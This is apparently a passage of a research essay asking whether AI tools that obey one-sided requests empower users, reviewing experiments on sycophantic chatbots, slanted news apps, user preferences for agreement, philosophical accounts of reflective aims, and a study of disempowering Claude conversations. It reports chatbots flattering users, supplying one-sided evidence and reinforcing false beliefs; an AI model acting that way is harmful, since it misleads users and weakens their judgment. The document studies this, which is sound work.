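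Users don't seem to mind broader answers. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people write a question about age and mental ability, then gave them either a narrow or a balanced chatbot answer. The balanced answers led to different beliefs, and people rated them as no less useful or relevant. Relying on users to broaden their own searches worked less well. Prompting people to do a second search didn't weaken the link between their old and new beliefs. Asking them beforehand to imagine the opposite search cut the gap between the benefits and risks groups roughly in half, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale.

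### Examples picked to fit a guess

A person testing an idea may ask for examples instead of arguments. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. They showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people guess something narrower, such as "each number goes up by two".

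Participants stated a guess, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, and got a new example from a chatbot. They did this for three rounds. The researchers varied how the chatbot picked its examples:

| Examples from the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
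| Default chatbot, no instructions on picking examples | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A fifth chatbot had instructions to praise participants' thinking but none about examples, and 11.8% of the participants who used it found the rule. The chatbots in the confirming and disconfirming groups were supposed to give only examples that satisfied the true rule, which was three even numbers. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits both her guess and the true rule, so she couldn't learn from it that her guess is too narrow.

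The confirming chatbot's effect on confidence is clearer than its effect on discovery. People who saw fitting examples became more confident, while people who saw conflicting ones became much less confident. Only 8.4% of the first group found the rule, against 14.1% of the second, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The default chatbot's results were statistically equivalent to the confirming chatbot's on both measures.

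Random examples beat constant opposition by about two to one, probably because a chatbot that always opposes the user also chooses its evidence according to what she believes. If she guesses "goes up by two", it might answer 2-8-14. This refutes her guess, but she could still think that the numbers must go up in equal steps. A random example such as 18-4-10 would rule out both ideas. This is a problem for the proposal that AI should act as a provocateur, at least if provoking means always taking the other side, because a fair sample of the evidence would help the user more.

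About 16% of the random group never gave a final confidence rating, the highest share of any group. Even if all of them had failed to find the rule, the group's discovery rate would still have been about 25%. A more serious limitation is that the puzzle took around five minutes and nobody cared about the answer. Also, nobody had asked the confirming chatbot to confirm anything. It gave people the same examples they would have got by typing "show me examples that fit my rule", but they didn't know the examples had been chosen that way.

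### Feeling in the right

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, in *Science*) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict from a Reddit forum where users ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked cases in which the forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong but OpenAI's GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had supposedly done. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticized their actions.

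People who got the endorsing replies felt 62% and 43% more "in the right" in the imagined conflicts and 25% more in the real ones. They were also 28%, 21% and 10% less willing, respectively, to apologize or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those with an endorsing AI apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Endorsing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect.

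Participants trusted a reply less when they knew it came from an AI than when they thought a person had written it, but it influenced them equally. Many described the endorsing chatbot as objective, fair or honest, and the effect was stronger among those who saw it as objective. Someone who asked for the endorsement should find it harder to mistake the chatbot for an objective adviser.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, people in the first experiment talked about gun control with an ordinary chatbot, one told to validate their view, or one told to question it. A control group talked to a chatbot about dogs and cats. The second experiment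 covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and challenging ones did the opposite. People saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased.

In the third experiment, some chatbots offered facts on the participant's side, while others only expressed agreement. The one-sided facts were mostly responsible for making attitudes more extreme and certain, while the validation made the conversation more enjoyable. If this holds for requests as well, "tell me I'm right" may do less damage than "give me only the evidence on my side", because agreement would make a user feel good without giving her what looks like a reason to strengthen her view.

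### Slanted advice that brought people together

Most researchers would probably expect from all this that agreeable AI pushes people further in whatever direction they were already leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 of them, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, to forecast the result of their experiment with 1,500 people. About 82% predicted that talking to a slanted chatbot would drive people with opposite leanings further apart. (The survey had just brought up sycophancy, which may have pushed the forecasts in that direction.)

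Each participant in the experiment made ten decisions from a set of 30. The set included sharing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings, choosing between savings and stocks, and judging a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning. In some rounds they then decided straight away, and in others they used a chatbot for two and a half to four minutes before deciding.

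Without a chat, people with opposite leanings made choices about one standard deviation apart. Talking to the chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, even though the chatbot gave a 63% surplus of supporting arguments. Only 10% of the experts had expected convergence this large. Choices showed at least marginally significant convergence in ten of the 30 decisions and moved apart in one, about how much to pay for coffee.

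The more slanted version of the chatbot had instructions to help people feel confident in their leaning. The share of its arguments that supported that leaning rose from 62% to 77%, and the convergence compared with not chatting fell to 0.03 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

Participants didn't prefer the extra slant either. On five-point scales, they rated this chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again. These differences are tiny, but they go against the idea that users will reward companies for more flattery. Each of the 102 other AI models tested with the experiment's standard opening messages gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average, and this imbalance had shown no upward trend since 2024.

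Two findings give some support to the explanation that people extract the information in slanted advice and adjust for the slant they expect. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate. People who used AI at least weekly, and so had more experience with its answers, converged more than others. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the convergence itself, because frequent users may differ from other people in many ways.

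Their participants seem to have coped with slant much better than Brenner's students did. One reason could be practice, since people have had many conversations with agreeable chatbots and few have practiced predicting mock juries. But about 38% of the chatbot's arguments also opposed the participant's leaning, so participants had information about the other side to work with even if they adjusted badly for the slant. Brenner's one-sided readers got no opposing arguments, and in that respect they are closer to someone who types "give me only the reasons this is right".

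### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments with AI compared slanted answers with quite different things:

| Experiment | Compared with | Outcome | Effect of the slanted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | An AI that disapproved | Feeling in the right about a conflict | 25% to 62% higher |
| Rathje and colleagues | A chat about pets, among others | Political attitudes | More extreme and certain |
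| Batista and Griffiths | AIs that picked other examples | Finding a rule | Low discovery, higher confidence |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat | 30 decisions | Opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer |

Each experiment's comparison group limits what it can show. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, because people often read neutral replies as approval. Their results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the endorsing AI making people surer of themselves and how much from the disapproving AI making them less sure. People who hadn't talked to an AI might have felt almost as sure they were in the right as those the AI endorsed. Conlon and Schwardmann compared chatting with not chatting, but they didn't test a balanced chatbot, which might have improved decisions more than the slanted one did.

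This difference matters for premise 3. If the objector claims only that a one-sided answer is worse than a fair one for an undecided person, the findings of Batista and Griffiths and of Leung and Urminsky support her, and those of Conlon and Schwardmann don't contradict her. If she claims that a one-sided answer is worse than no answer, Conlon and Schwardmann's results count heavily against her, at least for answers that still contain some opposing arguments.

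The studies also seem to conflict over what users want because they compared different things. Cheng and colleagues found people 13% more likely to return to an endorsing AI than to a disapproving one, and Rathje and colleagues found that people chose agreeable chatbots over disagreeable ones. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. People can prefer agreement to criticism without wanting more agreement than they already get.

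Conlon and Schwardmann measured choices, often with real money at stake, while the other studies mostly measured beliefs or confidence. Higher confidence isn't always a bad sign. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became more confident after chatting, but they also became more accurate on the questions with correct answers. Batista and Griffiths found that confidence rose among people who had failed to find the rule, which is much more worrying.

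The studies also chose their tasks differently. Cheng and colleagues deliberately used imagined conflicts in which an AI had sided with someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong. This is a sensible way to study the effects of bad endorsement, but it can't show how often AI advice is bad. Conlon and Schwardmann took their 30 decisions from an earlier study, so they couldn't pick ones that suited a hypothesis. They found no significant difference between moral and other decisions, or between those with and without a correct answer. But none of the decisions resembled a quarrel with a sister or an argument about abortion, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are involved.

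The political experiments show that the two teams disagree less than they seem to. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues found that standard chatbots had no effect on political attitudes, and that only those explicitly told to agree or disagree sometimes shifted them. Both teams therefore found that an ordinary chatbot, though slanted, doesn't push people to extremes. They still disagree about the effect of a chatbot told to take the user's side, which is the kind a one-sided request creates.

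A rough calculation suggests why obeying such a request could be worse than the flattery people now get by default. Across the decisions and chatbots Conlon and Schwardmann studied, each extra percentage point of supporting arguments was associated with 0.011 standard deviations less convergence between people with opposite leanings. If that trend continued as the share of supporting arguments rose from 77% to 100%, these people would end up about 0.2 standard deviations further apart than if they had not chatted. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the averages they measured, and people who had asked for the slant might discount it more.

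### Nobody ordered the bias

None of these AI experiments tested how bias affects users who knowingly asked for it. Cheng and colleagues, Batista and Griffiths, and Conlon and Schwardmann all set the slant themselves and didn't tell participants about it. Some of Rathje's participants chose a validating chatbot, but people saw those chatbots as unbiased, so choosing one was hardly a request for bias. Leung and Urminsky's participants wrote their own queries, mostly without meaning to slant them. Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, used prompts that explicitly asked for evidence supporting "my own view", but studied how six AI models replied, not how the replies affected readers. Chopra and colleagues' work on customized news is closer, though it mainly concerns what readers ask for.

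Almost all of this evidence also comes from single sessions. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed people for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, but they studied how users approached their close relationships. Chandra's simulated spirals took up to 100 rounds, far longer than any experiment described here.

The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could recruit people who are undecided on a question, have half of them type a request for a one-sided list, and give both halves the same list. If those who typed the request moved less toward the list's conclusion, the user-direction criterion would track something that protects users. Comparing both groups with a third given a balanced list and a fourth given no list would show whether that protection is enough.

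Two older lines of research, neither involving AI, come closer to the case where people deliberately ask for one-sided answers. *Hedonism as a motive for information search* reports experiments in which people chose among psychics, some of whom were biased toward predicting good outcomes. People who sought out the positively biased psychics became more confident. But they had chosen those psychics themselves, so they may have differed from the other participants to begin with.

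The other, more surprising result comes from *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, in which researchers told some people to search the web to confirm what they were already inclined to think about a piece of misinformation. Searching reduced false belief whatever goal people had, and the drop was largest among those who were inclined to believe the misinformation and were told to confirm it, though searching also worsened people's feelings toward South Korea and ethnic Koreans in Japan. People looking for confirmation probably kept running into corrections because the web pages they found weren't written to fit their wishes. An AI that obeyed the same instruction would leave those corrections out.

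## How many people want one-sided answers

One undecided person who asks for a one-sided answer is enough for a counterexample to the user-direction criterion. But premise 5, that a stricter test would avoid the mistake without doing users greater harm, depends on how many such people there are. A stricter test would affect everyone who uses an AI system, so if very few people ask for one-sided answers while still deciding, it would hinder many users to protect a few.

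Researchers have mostly studied this question indirectly. They have recorded how often people choose slanted news when a neutral version is one tap away, which of three chatbots people want to keep talking to after trying them, and what some users write in their settings. People seem to prefer facts in some of these studies and agreement in others.

### A news app with a political slider

Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *News Customization with AI*, ran the closest test of slant that users set for themselves. They built a news app, TailorMadeTimes, that used AI to rewrite Associated Press articles. Readers could move a slider to make every article simpler, more entertaining, more positive or more negative, but could apply only one change at a time. One group also had a slider for liberal and conservative versions. Another group instead had a "Facts Only" option, which the app described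 as less opinionated. Both groups began with the "Regular" version, a plain summary of the original article.

The political versions differed mostly in wording and emphasis. One article from February 2025 was about Republican lawmakers' concerns over the Trump administration's government reforms. In the Regular headline, the lawmakers "push back". In the conservative one, they balance support for the reforms with local concerns, and in the liberal one, the plan faces "bipartisan criticism for overreach".

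About 3,500 Americans downloaded the app, including some who got a fixed version without sliders. For ten days, Chopra and colleagues paid them a dollar for each day they read at least three articles, whatever settings they used. Democrats with the political slider spent 24% of their reading time in the liberal setting, and Republicans spent 25% of theirs in the conservative one. Both spent more time in the Regular version (38% and 39%), and hardly anyone used the slider to see how the other side would present a story. Readers in the group with Facts Only spent 46% of their time in that setting, even though they had to turn it on, and only 18% in Regular. Democrats and Republicans differed little in this.

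These are shares of reading time, not of readers. But people mostly tried the settings early on and then stuck with one, so probably about a quarter of Democrats and Republicans preferred news that leaned their way. Non-voters spent only 8% of their time in the two political settings, compared with 27% for voters.

No group could choose between Facts Only and the political versions, so the results don't establish that people prefer facts to slant by about two to one. Use of the other settings hardly differed between the groups, so Facts Only seems to have drawn its readers partly from Regular, which lost 19 points, and partly from people who would otherwise have read a political version, since those versions took up 25% of the first group's time. Some of these people might have chosen the liberal or conservative setting over Facts Only if they had been offered both.

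In a separate experiment with 5,005 people, 6.8% downloaded the app when it had no sliders, 9.4% when it had the political slider and 9.7% when it had Facts Only. The political version did about as well as the Facts Only version, but both also had the same three other sliders, which may have been the main attraction.

The one-quarter figure may also overstate the demand for one-sided news. People who had said beforehand that news articles were too conservative spent more time in the liberal setting, and those who had said articles were too liberal spent more time in the conservative one. A Democrat who thinks ordinary reporting leans right may choose the liberal version because she believes, perhaps wrongly, that it is accurate, rather than to avoid the other side's evidence.

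### Slant without missing facts

After ten days, readers with the Facts Only option were 0.19 standard deviations more satisfied with their news than readers without sliders, and readers with the political slider were 0.09 standard deviations more satisfied. Neither group did better or worse on a news quiz, grew more hostile to the other party, or took more partisan positions on issues such as immigration and gun control. Chopra and colleagues' estimates were precise enough to rule out large effects.

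The app couldn't do what a one-sided request usually asks for, which limits how far a defender of the user-direction criterion can cite this as evidence that people can safely set their own slant. Its AI writers had instructions not to omit or invent facts, and in a check of 59,092 article versions, the rewrites contained 96.5% of the core facts in the Regular versions. Every reader also had the same articles to choose from. A reader on the conservative setting might read that inflation was still above its target, and one on the liberal setting that it was well down from its peak, but both would learn what had happened.

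In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people's attitudes became more extreme mostly because of one-sided facts. The news app removed those facts, so it can't show what happens when someone tells a chatbot to skip the studies in which fasting didn't work.

The slant was also mild. When people compared a political version of an article with the Regular one, about 70% could tell which was more liberal or more conservative, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Readers spent only about four minutes a day in the app. Chopra and colleagues gave some people only liberal or only conservative versions, and those people didn't become noticeably more polarized either, so readers leaving the slider alone doesn't explain the lack of polarization.

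### When people know what is missing

Three of the same economists, Chopra, Haaland and Roth, had already tested whether people avoid a source that they know leaves facts out. *The Demand for News* (2024) reports two experiments with about 5,000 Biden and Trump voters. In the first, participants read that Congress's nonpartisan budget office had estimated that a proposed $15 minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. Half the participants then learned that *The Boston Herald* had reported only the lost jobs, and half that it had reported both figures. (The newspaper had published both kinds of article.) The second experiment used a Republican healthcare plan, and the selective article mentioned the rise in people without insurance but not the cut in the deficit. Participants in both experiments could then sign up for a weekly newsletter of the *Herald*'s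 articles on economic policy.

Fewer people signed up for the newsletter when the newspaper had slanted its reporting toward the other side. When it had left out the fact that helped Democrats, sign-ups among Biden voters fell by 8.6 percentage points, from 18.1%. When it had left out the fact that helped Republicans, sign-ups among Trump voters fell by 5.2 points, from 19.1%. Slant toward people's own side made no significant difference, with a fall of 2.6 points among Biden voters and a rise of 0.5 points among Trump voters. Yet both groups expected the newsletter to be less accurate when the newspaper had left out either fact.

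People who cared only about accuracy would have avoided slant in either direction. If people had only wanted their views confirmed, more of them should have signed up when the newspaper favored their side, but that didn't happen. The researchers fitted a model of the decision to these results and found that accuracy and confirmation mattered about equally.

The newsletter is closer to a one-sided request than the news app is, because its slant came from leaving out a fact and people knew about the omission. Many of them seem willing to accept omissions in their favor without particularly seeking them out. But they could only accept or decline the newsletter. If they could have swapped it for one that reported both figures, more of them might have cared about the difference.

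People choosing an AI tool have shown a stronger preference for their own side. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) let 293 Americans choose between two AI fact-checkers after seeing examples of the news outlets each one relied on. One list included *The Guardian* and MSNBC, and the other included Fox News and Breitbart. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning fact-checker, and among conservatives, 64.2% chose the right-leaning one.

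Three quarters of moderates also chose the left-leaning fact-checker, so it probably had some general appeal, which makes the liberals' choice less striking and the conservatives' more so. But neither group had a neutral option, and a liberal who trusts *The Guardian* may simply have picked the fact-checker she expected to be right. She would have lost little accuracy by doing so, since both fact-checkers correctly judged at least 80% of true headlines and 85% of false ones.

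### After trying three chatbots

Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 people to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on, then discuss it briefly with three chatbots, known only as Models A, B and C. One was sycophantic and affirmed participants' views, one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned their reasoning. Asked which they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

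The people who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.

A person can want to return to the chatbot that seemed to understand her best without wanting to hear that she is right. She may not have realized that it would have supported her sister just as warmly if her sister had typed first. The neutral chatbot may also have seemed cold, because the researchers used a second AI step to remove validating or affirming language from its replies. Some people may have chosen the other chatbot for its warmth rather than its agreement.

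In a three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people either to discuss personal topics with one of the three chatbots in 12 sessions or to use no chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot kept finding the conversations more helpful and felt increasingly understood. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people.

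People respond similarly when the subject isn't personal. In Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), 200 people each discussed policies such as a four-day workweek with one of four versions of a chatbot. The version told to put accuracy ahead of agreement scored 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version, and came last for satisfaction. But the two sycophantic versions did no better than the default one, which fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that participants didn't prefer extra slant. People may have disliked the accurate version's tone more than its disagreement with them, and the experiment can't separate the two.

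People favor agreement less strongly when they compare individual replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets in which people judged which of several AI replies was better. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

### What people write in their settings

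None of these people had to write a request. In *Epistemic Alignment*, Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025) collected 128 examples from Reddit forums about AI of custom instructions, the standing orders that users write for a chatbot. In many of them, users asked for the opposite of confirmation. One user told the AI to examine what she said and challenge any faults it found. Another wanted it to have "interesting opinions" that didn't have to match the user's own, and others asked for varied viewpoints on contentious subjects.

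This is encouraging, but it can't show that requests for agreement are rare. Clark and colleagues sorted the instructions into ten categories, including one for avoiding sycophancy but none for requests to agree, so an instruction like "always take my side" could have gone uncounted. People who post their instructions on Reddit are also sharing something they think is clever, and few would post an instruction like that.

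Custom instructions also mostly reflect what users want to change, which is a problem here. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the default chatbot agreed with a user's stated opinion 72% to 80% of the time on questions where a neutral one would agree about 50% of the time. Users who want the chatbot to argue with them therefore have to write an instruction, while those who like agreement have little reason to.

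Some of the instructions could produce one-sided answers by accident. Users often told the AI to drop its disclaimers, and one told it to avoid "qualifiers". An AI following that instruction might not mention that the evidence for a diet comes from a single small trial, which the user would probably want to know.

### Do labels make people choose accuracy?

The news app and the three chatbots suggest an attractive explanation for the mixed results. Perhaps people favor accuracy when they choose deliberately between labeled options, and agreement when they choose after a pleasant chat. The studies differ in other ways too:

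| Study | Subject | What people knew about the slant | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chopra and colleagues, news app | News | Labels on every setting | How to spend reading time | 24% to 25% on their own side's version; 46% on Facts Only in another group |
| Chopra and colleagues, newsletter | Economic policy | Which fact the newspaper had left out | Whether to sign up | No significant change when the slant favored their side |
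| He and colleagues | Political headlines | Examples of the outlets each tool used | One of two fact-checkers | 88.8% of liberals and 64.2% of conservatives chose their own side's |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal advice | Only what they noticed while chatting | One of three chatbots | 54.6% chose the sycophantic one |

The news app provides a partial test of the explanation, because more than half of its users got one fixed version with no label. After the daily payments stopped, people with the "More Negative" version spent almost as much time in the app as people with the Regular one. Among readers who could choose their version by its label, the negative one took up about 1% of reading time. Labeled choices clearly changed what people read, but this is evidence that people avoid gloomy news when it is labeled, not that they avoid slanted news. Also, readers with a fixed version could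 avoid it only by closing the app.

The newsletter and the fact-checkers are evidence against the explanation, because people chose them deliberately and with a fair idea of their slant, yet tolerated the slant or preferred it when it favored their side. The evidence better fits the weaker claim that most people reading news will choose a clearly labeled neutral option if they have one, which the newsletter's readers and the fact-checkers' users didn't. But the support for even this claim comes from a single app, and "Facts Only" is a flattering name for a setting. Fewer people might have chosen one called "The Case Against My View", although an undecided person might learn more from it.

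Ibrahim's participants had a neutral option, but most didn't choose it. This may be because it had no label, because people with a personal problem want comfort more than people reading the news do, or because they had just enjoyed talking to a different chatbot. The outcomes aren't comparable either, since one is reading time over ten days and the other is a single choice at the end of a survey. The chatbot experiment would be more informative if the researchers told half the participants beforehand that one of the models agrees with whatever people tell it, and checked whether that half chose it less often. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest testing this kind of transparency.

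Another planned experiment could show whether people like agreement for its own sake. Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026) registered the design in May 2026 in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*. In it, 800 Americans answer multiple-choice questions and rate an AI's answer to each one. The AI's answer may be right or wrong, and may agree or disagree with the participant's. Half the participants learn the correct answer before rating the AI's, and half learn it afterward. A participant who doesn't yet know the correct answer may rate an agreeing answer highly because she thinks she is right, and therefore that the AI is too. If she knows they are both wrong and still rates the AI's answer highly, she evidently likes agreement itself. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

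Researchers at MIT have a separate project under way and haven't published results either. LaMontagne explains in *AI Sycophancy* that they distinguish an answer that shifts toward what the user believes from flattery and reassurance in the AI's wording. Ibrahim's participants may have wanted only the flattery and reassurance, in which case a chatbot could make them feel understood and still tell them they were wrong.

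## The reply that empowerment serves a user's reflective aims

A defender of the user-direction criterion can accept that one-sided lists mislead people and still deny that the criterion counts them as empowering. The woman weighing the start-up's offer wants to choose well. She typed "give me only the reasons this is right" because she was excited, and if a friend had calmly reminded her how little she could learn from such a list, she would have asked for something else. On this reply, only her reflective aim counts, meaning the goal she would endorse after informed and calm reflection. A tool that does what she typed in case (a) serves some other goal, so it doesn't empower her.

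This reply rejects premise 2, that a user sets the tool's goal by making a one-sided request. It also separates the three cases that the plain criterion treats alike. A woman who has signed and can't sleep would probably still want comfort after thinking it over, and one who has to persuade her husband would still want a brief. The difficult part is explaining what a reflective aim is and how anyone could find out what a given user's is.

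### Wanting to want something

The best-known philosophical basis for the reply is Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. Frankfurt is most interested in what he calls second-order volitions, in which a person wants a certain desire to move her to act. A doctor has a second-order desire but no second-order volition if he wants to feel an addict's craving in order to understand his patients, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug.

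Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug, wants the craving not to move him, and takes the drug anyway. Frankfurt thinks this man can meaningfully claim that the force moving him is not his own. Similarly, the woman in case (a) wants reassurance and also wants to find out whether she should go. If she would rather act on her desire to find out when she types her request, then the request came from a desire she doesn't want to act on.

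But she may have no view about which desire should win. On this one matter she would then resemble what Frankfurt calls a wanton, a creature that acts on its desires without caring which prevails. His account relies on attitudes people already have, so it can't give her a reflective aim if she has never thought about the question.

Second-order desires can also be mistaken. Pomona College lecture notes on the paper raise the possibility that someone would be freer if she acted on the desire she wishes she didn't have. A woman whose parents taught her to distrust ambition might wish she didn't want to leave her job, even though she really cares about leaving. A third-order desire could settle the matter, but a fourth-order desire might then overturn it. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Frankfurt asks in his later articles which of these higher desires a person identifies with wholeheartedly.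 Someone who is still torn would then have no settled reflective aim for a tool to serve.

### The advice of a better-informed self

Another account, in Railton's essay collection *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), defines what is good for someone by means of an imaginary adviser, and doesn't depend on what the person has already thought about. The adviser, A+, is the person, A, with full knowledge of himself and his circumstances, a perfect imagination and faultless reasoning about means and ends. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to be in A's position.

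Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. Lonnie-Plus chooses for Lonnie's situation, not his own, and this matters for the woman with the job offer. Her fully informed self would have no use for a list, since she already knows whether the job would suit her, but she might want her uninformed self to read a balanced one.

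But she might not, which is a problem for anyone who uses Railton's adviser to define empowerment. The adviser knows how the start-up will turn out. If it will thrive and the woman is too timid to accept, the adviser may want her to read the one-sided list, because that is the most likely way to get her to say yes. If it will fail, the adviser may prefer an equally one-sided list of reasons against. Whether the tool empowered her would then depend on whether the company succeeds, and the criterion would need the outside verdict it was meant to avoid.

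The reply therefore needs a less knowledgeable adviser, who understands how the AI makes the list and how little it can teach her, but doesn't know how the job will go. The word "informed" in the definition of a reflective aim has to mean informed only about the request.

### Choices that mislead a well-meaning provider

If people sometimes act against their own considered preferences, a provider can't learn those preferences just by watching what they do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips, so the host refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping the host would take it away. If the guest had been eating salad instead, refilling the bowl would have been right.

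Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having a thoughtful side and an impulsive side. The thoughtful side wants to read a certain number of items in a feed. After each item, there is some chance *p* that the impulsive side moves on to the next one before the thoughtful side can consider leaving. They call this chance "moreishness". On average, the user reads *p*/(1 − *p*) more items than she wanted.

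Suppose she wants five items on average and each of those is worth 2 to her, while every item she reads costs her 1 in time she could have spent on something else. Their formulas then give these results:

| Moreishness | Items she wants | Items she reads | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| 90% | 5 | 14 | −4 |

A platform that raises moreishness from 50% to 80% will see her read one and a half times as much, and may conclude that she is happier even though she has lost most of the benefit. At 90% she would be better off never opening the app, and in the model she stops using it. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why some of the heaviest users of social media suddenly delete their accounts. All of this can happen without a greedy platform, because the one in the model aims only to make its users happy.

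This gives the defender a reason to distrust choices like those of the people who tried three chatbots and picked a sycophantic one. But the defender can't use the model to show that the thoughtful side's preferences should take priority, because Kleinberg and colleagues assume from the start that those are the person's actual preferences. Scrolling is also easier to dismiss as an impulse than a typed request is, since someone who writes "give me only the reasons this is right" has at least decided what to ask for.

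### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Mrinank Sharma at Anthropic, turned a similar idea into something researchers could look for in real conversations. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that:

1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
2. her value judgments are not authentic to her values; or
3. her actions are out of line with her values.

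Sharma and his coauthors use "values" to mean lasting principles that guide a person across many situations, not what she happens to want in one of them. The second and third conditions are therefore close to the reflective reply. The first is different because someone has to know what is true to apply it.

The researchers had AI models examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025, and rate each relevant conversation's potential to disempower the user in any of the three ways. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, which occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user in at least one way, compared with under 1% of those about software.

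The ratings measure the potential for disempowerment, not actual harm. Sharma and his coauthors give the example of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what he understands about his illness. She has the potential to disempower him, but she doesn't if she acts in what he considers his best interests. Likewise, a conversation gets a higher rating when the user regularly hands important decisions to Claude, even if Claude decides exactly as the user would have on reflection. The ratings are also rough. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a model that confused moderate cases with severe ones would still meet that standard.

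The researchers found signs of actual harm less often. The user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against her values in 0.018%. These figures are probably underestimates, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

The best evidence for the reflective reply is a group of about 50 cases in which people sent partners, relatives and exes messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict might. They had received the help they wanted and then disowned the result. But in another group of about 50 cases, people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, and most still believed them when the conversation ended.

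Users' ratings didn't reveal the problem either. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but those in which users seemed to have acted against their values got one less often. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less agreeable answer.

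The study also didn't separate users who had told Claude to agree with them from those who had asked a real question and received flattery. Beliefs were most often at risk because Claude validated what the user already thought, typically after the user had sought validation. But a user can seek validation without telling Claude to agree, for example by asking "am I crazy?" The figures therefore don't measure how often one-sided requests disempower the people who make them.

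### Someone has to work out the aim

The woman's reflective aim isn't clear from her eight words, so a tool that serves it must rely on an inference, in practice made by a model the provider trained. If the provider earns money from recruitment advertising, its model might infer that, on reflection, she would want to be braver. A more cautious company's model might infer that she would want to hear about the mortgage. Both companies could claim to serve her reflective aim, and it would be hard for her or anyone else to show that either was wrong.

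This puts the defender in a dilemma. If the user's typed request sets the goal, the obedient tool in case (a) counts as empowering and the counterexample stands. If her inferred aim sets it, the provider has helped set the goal, which the criterion was supposed to rule out. The criterion also loses its main practical advantage, which was that nobody had to judge what is true. Someone must now judge what each user would want if she thought about it, and that is no easier to check. *Who's in Charge?* similarly warns that an AI which replaces a user's value judgments with its own risks disempowering her, however good its intentions.

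The defender can fairly answer that all help involves some inference. When someone searches for "caffeine health risks", a tool that adds the benefits fills a gap in what she typed, and she can correct the tool if the inference is wrong. The woman with the job offer left no such gap. She wrote "only", so inferring that she wants the reasons against contradicts her. The reply therefore works well for people who slant their questions by accident but less well for those who do so deliberately, and the objection is about the second group.

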